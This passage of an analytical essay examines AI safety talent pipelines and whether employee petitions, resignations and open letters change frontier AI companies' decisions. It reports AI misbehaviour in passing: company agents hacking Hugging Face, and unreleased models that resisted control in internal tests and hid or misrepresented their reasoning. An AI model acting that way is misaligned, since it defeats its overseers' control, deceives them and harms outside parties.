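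The employers MATS interviewed were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so even organisations with money to spare hire only people who need little help. The employers also wanted "research taste", meaning the ability to pick promising questions and drop bad ones without being told. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, more than ten hiring managers said they wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk.

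The shortages extend beyond research. Policy groups need people with experience working in government. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world work on AI safety. Openings for generalists, such as operations managers, often draw hundreds of applicants, but hardly any meet the employer's expectations. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours board require information security skills, which few programmes teach.

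Employers in any field would like experienced, independent and committed staff, so saying they want them doesn't prove an unusual shortage. Żurek had been in the field for four months when she published the review, and it draws heavily on posts by MATS and Coefficient Giving, as she acknowledges. Thomas-Walters suggests checking how long vacancies stay open and why searches fail, which would be better evidence than asking managers what they want.

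If the employers are right, though, a typical fellowship graduate competes for the jobs that are easiest to fill. A course that trained experienced managers or security engineers for safety work might add more to the field, even with a lower placement rate. MATS has begun to move in this direction with a track for people who want to start new organisations.

### Whether more researchers is the right aim

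One commenter on Bergal's argument claimed that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research, and most of it by helping others understand what is happening with AI and what could be done about it. The commenter would welcome programmes that put people in a position to inform others accurately, but expects harm from programmes that send people wherever the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that standard, getting a fellow into a safety job at a frontier company might count as a failure.

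Someone else replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators, whatever they go on to do. That is probably true of technical fellowships but much less true of jobs in journalism or a congressional office.

Many researchers also consider some of their colleagues' research roughly useless or even harmful, according to *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*. For a funder who agrees, added researchers are not all equally valuable, and what each person worked on matters more than the cost per person in the earlier table.

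### Training people while AI learns to do research

Another commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028. If so, perhaps half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never match AI systems at research, so the commenter would already spend less on attracting beginners.

The employers MATS interviewed partly agreed. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and models have improved a lot since those interviews. Senior engineers also got more out of AI tools, because they noticed when the tools produced badly designed code, while juniors often accepted it. This makes the shortage of senior people worse. The usual remedy is to train juniors and wait, but that takes too long for someone who expects only two more years of useful human research.

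Bergal thinks most capacity building is still worthwhile even if very little time remains. She has often seen people, including some university students, start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, though she accepts that the case for programmes aimed at schools is weaker if time is short. Policy and communications work may also be harder to automate than experiments. Some people in the field expect Anthropic's staff to give away large sums, which would make good people and projects scarcer than money.

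In the earlier example, the cost of each extra year of work depends heavily on the forecast of how long human safety work will stay useful. The programme added 20 people and might also have brought 60 others into the field six months sooner. If human safety work stays useful for five years after the fellowship ends, the added people contribute 100 years of work and the early arrivals 30, at about $38,000 per extra year. If it stays useful for only one year, the added people contribute 20 years and the early arrivals still contribute 30, at $100,000 per extra year.

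Shorter forecasts therefore make training more expensive for what it achieves, and they change which programmes look best. Getting capable people into jobs quickly, which is what Kidd says MATS is for, becomes worth more than persuading beginners. But the calculation assumes that a year of work is always worth the same. If one person can soon direct a hundred AI researchers, a year from someone who knows which experiments to run could be worth more than a whole career was before. The work of someone who can't tell good results from bad might be worth nothing.

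## Do concerned employees change what AI companies do?

Hiring more concerned people won't improve AI companies' big decisions unless someone there listens to them. Since 2018, employees of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried private persuasion, petitions, resignations and public warnings. The known cases may understate employees' influence, because the news rarely covers an employee privately talking a manager out of a bad plan.

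### Safety policies that spread and then loosened

Frontier safety policies are the most hopeful example of employees influencing AI companies from within. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Anthropic staff behind the first policy wanted the company to promise that it would stop if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. They had little trouble getting this because the founders wanted it too. Safety staff at the other companies could then point to a competitor that had already done it.

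80,000 Hours credits Anthropic's example with leading other companies to adopt safety policies, but governments were also pressing for them. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind published its policy days before a second summit in Seoul. The policies were also easy to adopt, since no model was yet near the levels that would trigger the strictest precautions.

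The commitments loosened as models improved. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

OpenAI's policy still includes a pledge to pause development if a model reaches "critical" risk. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought a model might have reached that level, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI hasn't said whether it agrees. It deactivated the unreleased model involved, and Altman said the incident had forced a pause in training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows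 for safety slowdown*. So the company took roughly the step its policy describes without conceding that the policy required it. Safety staff can cite a policy like this in an argument, but managers decide whether a model has reached critical risk.

### What OpenAI promised its safety teams

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. They needed a lot of computing power, and OpenAI publicly promised them 20% of what it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

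For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to 20%. Its chips came out of an ordinary budget that managers reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team received only 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Shlegeris imagined ten concerned people at a careless company getting 3%. This team apparently got less, even though it had about 25 people, a cofounder in charge and a public promise.

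OpenAI had never defined the promise clearly. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Chips were also scarce after ChatGPT's success. But the promise was getting easier to keep, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity tripled every year, that amount would be about 2% of the total two years later.

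The team's influence depended heavily on Sutskever, whom Kahn's sources described as its only member with enough political capital to win arguments about chips. He stopped working at OpenAI after joining a failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the team's chip shortage then got worse, though another said it had been bad from the start.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted to emphasize testing models under development over theoretical ways to make future ones safe. That is a reasonable view about research and could explain why they closed the team, but it is a poor excuse for refusing the team chips while the public promise still stood. Later that month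 OpenAI announced a new safety committee with Altman among its leaders (Morris 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

An earlier promise to an insider had also failed. Before Dario Amodei left OpenAI, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand concerned a clause in the company's charter that committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first. Altman agreed, according to an account quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #16*. As OpenAI was closing a deal with Microsoft, Amodei found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud, though Altman says he doesn't remember this. Even as a senior executive with a specific demand that his boss had accepted, Amodei had no way to enforce it except to leave.

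OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and disbanded it in early 2026, so the team lasted a little longer than Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that its seven members moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". This is weaker evidence than the end of Superalignment that OpenAI disregards its staff, because the team was small, its main job wasn't technical research, and nobody has reported that its members fought to keep it. Still, anyone who joins OpenAI to work on a particular long-term problem should expect the team to change within a year or two.

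### Google's drone contract

The best-known victory for concerned staff came at Google in 2018, when employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Roughly 4,000 of them signed a petition, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several resigned. They had leverage because good engineers were hard to find and could organise on Google's own mailing lists. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance.

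Maven brought in very little revenue compared with advertising, so Google could give it up easily. The principles seemed to cost Google more later that year, when it withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract and said it couldn't be sure the work would comply with them. But Google also said it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

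Google removed its ban on weapons work in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. By then staff were in a weaker position. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former engineer who had resigned over Maven explained that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder, and that layoffs across the industry had reduced workers' bargaining power.

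### The revolt that brought back Sam Altman

Employees' power over an AI company was at its greatest in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff used it against a board that had been trying to restrain the chief executive, Sam Altman. The nonprofit board could fire Altman if it thought he was endangering the mission. It fired him on 17 November, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Concerned insiders had helped to bring this about. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), staff including Sutskever and Amodei had compiled memos on Altman's alleged deceptions and manipulations, and some board members took the memos as proof against him.

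More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees wanted Altman back and signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board reinstated him within five days of firing him. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, and he and other directors who had voted for it left the board.

The staff may have had motives other than concern for the company's future. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the board had barely explained its decision. Microsoft, the largest investor, also wanted Altman back, so the employees weren't solely responsible for his return. But the episode complicates the hope that staff will restrain AI companies, because a few safety-minded insiders persuaded the board, which had formal authority, and nearly everyone else at the company then helped reverse its decision.

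### The Pentagon's demands in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful" purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon gave it until Friday 27 February to change its mind. The day before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and the total eventually reached almost a thousand.

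The signatories wanted both companies to refuse the same two uses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* quotes their argument that the government was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in. They hoped to make it easier for each company to hold out by showing that employees at both objected. But they didn't control either company's contracts, so a chief executive could still sign one despite the letter.

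The day after the letter appeared, Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company claimed the deal protected those limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left the company over the controversy (Fortune, 2026).

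Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees had objected, but customers were also boycotting ChatGPT. Google's staff raised similar objections, but the public was much less angry and Google conceded less, which suggests that pressure from customers mattered a lot.

The fullest account of what happened at Google is *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by Alex Turner, a research scientist there who spent months trying to prevent a deal. Turner says he doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but thought it might care about losing ten who were hard to replace, or just Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean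 to act and had lunch with him.

Turner also had a specific proposal for Google, a 25-page plan for a body to review military contracts. Google's cloud division would have held two of the seven seats, and delays would have been limited to ten days. If management overruled the body, all of Google's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They sent him to their subordinates, and he never got an assessment.

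Turner did have some effect. He persuaded Dean to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its challenge to the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk". The New York Times then reported that the brief, together with memories of Maven, had made some officials worry that Google might back out of a deal. The 2018 protest was still affecting Google's business eight years later, though only through these officials' concern.

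Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. on 27 April. More than 580 employees had just urged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Under the contract, the models "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google can't veto a lawful use and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat because the company hadn't announced it to staff.

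Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that such a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the final contract. This is a guess, and Google had other pressures to weigh. It had just watched the Pentagon order its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and it may have feared similar treatment more than losing Dean. OpenAI and xAI had also accepted similar terms, so Google could say that its refusal would change little.

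In February of that year, Google quit a $100 million drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. So a formal review can still stop a project that is obviously about weapons. Such a review is much less useful for a general-purpose model on a classified network, because Google may never learn how the military uses the model.

Resignations haven't changed the contract either. Turner left in June, as did a director quoted by Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The researcher Andreas Kirsch left in October over what he saw as Google's weak oversight of military AI, and the research engineer Sofia Liguori left later that month. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she couldn't keep working for a company that would help kill people. According to 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*,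 Google told the BBC that it reviews its public-sector contracts consistently and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns. Liguori said in the same report that colleagues were afraid of retaliation.

In May, DeepMind staff in the UK voted to unionise, hoping to form the first union at a frontier AI company (Nolan 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). A union could give them more bargaining power than a petition, because its members can act together again if the company refuses their first request.

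### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by AI company employees, appeared on 28 July 2026. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The list of signatories grew to 1,324 names by Willison's count and includes Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment.

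Most employees didn't sign. Figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* give the proportion at each company shortly after publication.

| Company | Signatories | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn probably overstates the number of employees, since these totals are far above the 11,000 that Olson estimated for four companies in March. The true shares could therefore be twice as high. In a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 early signatories (about a quarter) withheld their names. Some employees evidently thought signing was risky, even though chief scientists had signed too.

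Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but their staff probably hadn't persuaded them. The employees were mostly agreeing with their employers. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's wording.

Agreement can still be useful, because an executive who says that AI may need to slow down sounds less like someone protecting a lead when scientists at rival companies say the same. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, cited the employees when he called for mandatory rules a week later, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). He also cited the recent hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which might have led him to call for rules even without the employees'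 letter.

The statement also contained no demands on the companies. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it was too soft, and that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacks or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because clearer wording would have attracted fewer people. They're probably both right, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such letters to restrain a company, because it's much easier to collect a thousand signatures for something that managers already support.

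A month later, both companies had paused some training while they investigated the hacks. But OpenAI said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. This didn't contradict the statement, whose signatories had asked only for the ability to slow down later.

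### Leaving and speaking out

People who leave a company lose access to its decisions, but they should at least be free to discuss them. For years, departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

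The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back, and that the company would change its paperwork. OpenAI then released most former employees from the restriction. The former employees had little formal power, but a few were willing to risk a lot of money, and the press made the terms a scandal. It also helped that OpenAI could give them what they wanted without delaying a product or losing revenue.

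In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter calling for a "right to warn". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to block criticism about risk, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. A company can easily change its hotlines and promises, so the letter's most lasting effect was probably to encourage whistleblower laws.

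Similar restrictions remain elsewhere. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. She spoke anyway, on the grounds that stating facts isn't criticism.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 reached far more people than any of these protests. He had no special position in the company and didn't ask it for a specific concession. He wanted other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions". He had given up his Anthropic shares before a stock-market listing that could have made him very rich. Senator Bernie Sanders soon said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

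Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger is the company's head of alignment science. Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". It's unusual for a company's staff to say this openly and keep their jobs. Anthropic apparently tolerates frank speech about extinction, but such speech hasn't stopped it from building more powerful models.

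Critics thought that Coxon had wasted much of his audience's attention. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon gave no evidence of specific wrongdoing, named nobody who should resign and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz warned that vague fear would lead to terrible policy. This criticism is fair if the aim was to expose misconduct, since a regulator can't investigate a general sense that companies are reckless. But Coxon objected mainly to things the companies do openly, and revealing confidential details might have led to a lawsuit against him.

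It is also unclear how much of the political reaction was due to Coxon. The Hugging Face hack had already frightened people, and many voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. Sanders had been calling for AI regulation before Coxon resigned. A similar post two years earlier would probably have reached far fewer people. Anthropic went public that autumn as planned, so the resignation didn't noticeably change what the company did.

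### When employees got their way

Staff have done best when they asked for something simple that outsiders could check. Anyone could see whether Google had renewed the Maven contract, whether OpenAI had rehired Altman and whether it had dropped the threat to former employees' shares. The Superalignment team's share of OpenAI's chips was harder to check, because outsiders couldn't see how many the team had and even its members weren't sure how many they were supposed to get.

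Employees have won mostly when the company had little to lose by giving in or when powerful people wanted the same outcome. Google could easily afford to lose the Project Maven contract, and Microsoft also wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI. No public case yet shows employees forcing a frontier AI company to give up something very valuable for safety against its leaders' wishes.

Refusing the Pentagon's terms was expensive for Anthropic. The decision was Amodei's, but his employees may have made it easier. A company that has hired hundreds of people by promising to be responsible could lose many of them if it broke that promise, so its leaders have an extra reason to keep it. Recruits may therefore influence a company without organising a protest, though this would be very difficult to prove.

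A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why petitions often fail. Suppose a concession would cost a company $1 billion and losing an ordinary engineer costs it $2 million. If 600 people sign a petition and managers expect one in twenty of them to quit, the company stands to lose 30 people and $60 million, so it ignores the petition. Losing five top employees at $200 million each would cost it $1 billion, so their threat to quit could change its mind if managers believed it. The same reasoning explains why Turner concentrated on Dean and why OpenAI's board gave in when more than 90% of the staff threatened to leave.

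The threat also has to come before the decision. Dean left Google in August 2026, even though Pichai tried to keep him, but by then the contract was more than three months old. Turner notes that nothing public connects the departure to the Pentagon deal. Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job on the same day, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) links the upheaval to problems with Google's models. Managers can reduce the risk of an early revolt by keeping negotiations secret, as Google largely did.

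In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026), Turner concludes that society can't rely on principled people standing firm. He calls for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve, and eventually for legislation. One failed campaign can't show that working from the inside never helps, and Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But Google had written principles, a well-known pledge, hundreds of objectors and sympathetic executives, and together these didn't produce one enforceable limit.

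### Who stays when worried people leave

Resignations could make a company more reckless by removing the people most likely to object. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He described people giving up one by one, without coordination. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo's figures are estimates he gave four months after leaving, and they exclude staff who worked on the safety of existing products.

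Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on those who stayed and wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what was suitable. He warned of groupthink. When the most worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried overall, even if nobody changes their mind.

People who leave one AI company often go to another. Leike joined Anthropic, and Coxon moved there from OpenAI before leaving Anthropic too. This sorting might help explain why Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. But Anthropic also recruited worried people from the beginning, and its chief executive signed, which made signing safer for employees. Coxon's impression was that OpenAI's staff hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them and carried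 on anyway. If he's right, concentrating worried people in one company makes the others less careful and doesn't stop that company from developing advanced AI.

However, OpenAI still had worried employees two years after the exodus, when at least 350 of them signed the statement, including the company's chief scientist and head of safety. Signing a moderate letter takes much less commitment than spending a career on AGI safety, and many of the signatories must have joined after 2024. Still, new recruits and frightening events can replace some of the concern a company loses. Nobody seems to have measured whether the typical employee became more or less cautious.

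A resignation can also embolden people who stay, as Coxon's apparently did with Hubinger and Marks. People who leave can do things that insiders can't. After leaving, Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and published forecasts of where AI development might lead. He told Goldman he was glad he had worked at OpenAI, because he had learned a lot and probably made a positive difference, but wished he had left sooner. Shlegeris would worry about the 14 vacated positions, and that worry would be justified if nobody as concerned filled them.

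### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

The largest disagreement so far may still be going on inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

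The employees don't agree on a remedy. Some think researchers can fix the problem, others want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some think training should stop. Managers would prefer keeping models internal to a halt, because the company could still use them for its own research and sell products built with their help. But this wouldn't reduce the danger of a model escaping, and unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face hack.

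Several employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profits first and no longer understood how severe the risks were. That is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority, unless executives can be worried and go ahead anyway. The sources were anonymous and included people outside the companies, so their accounts can't show how common these views are.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. The delay is more concrete than most concessions employees have won, but Anthropic didn't tell Mills how long it lasted or whether its staff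 had asked for it.
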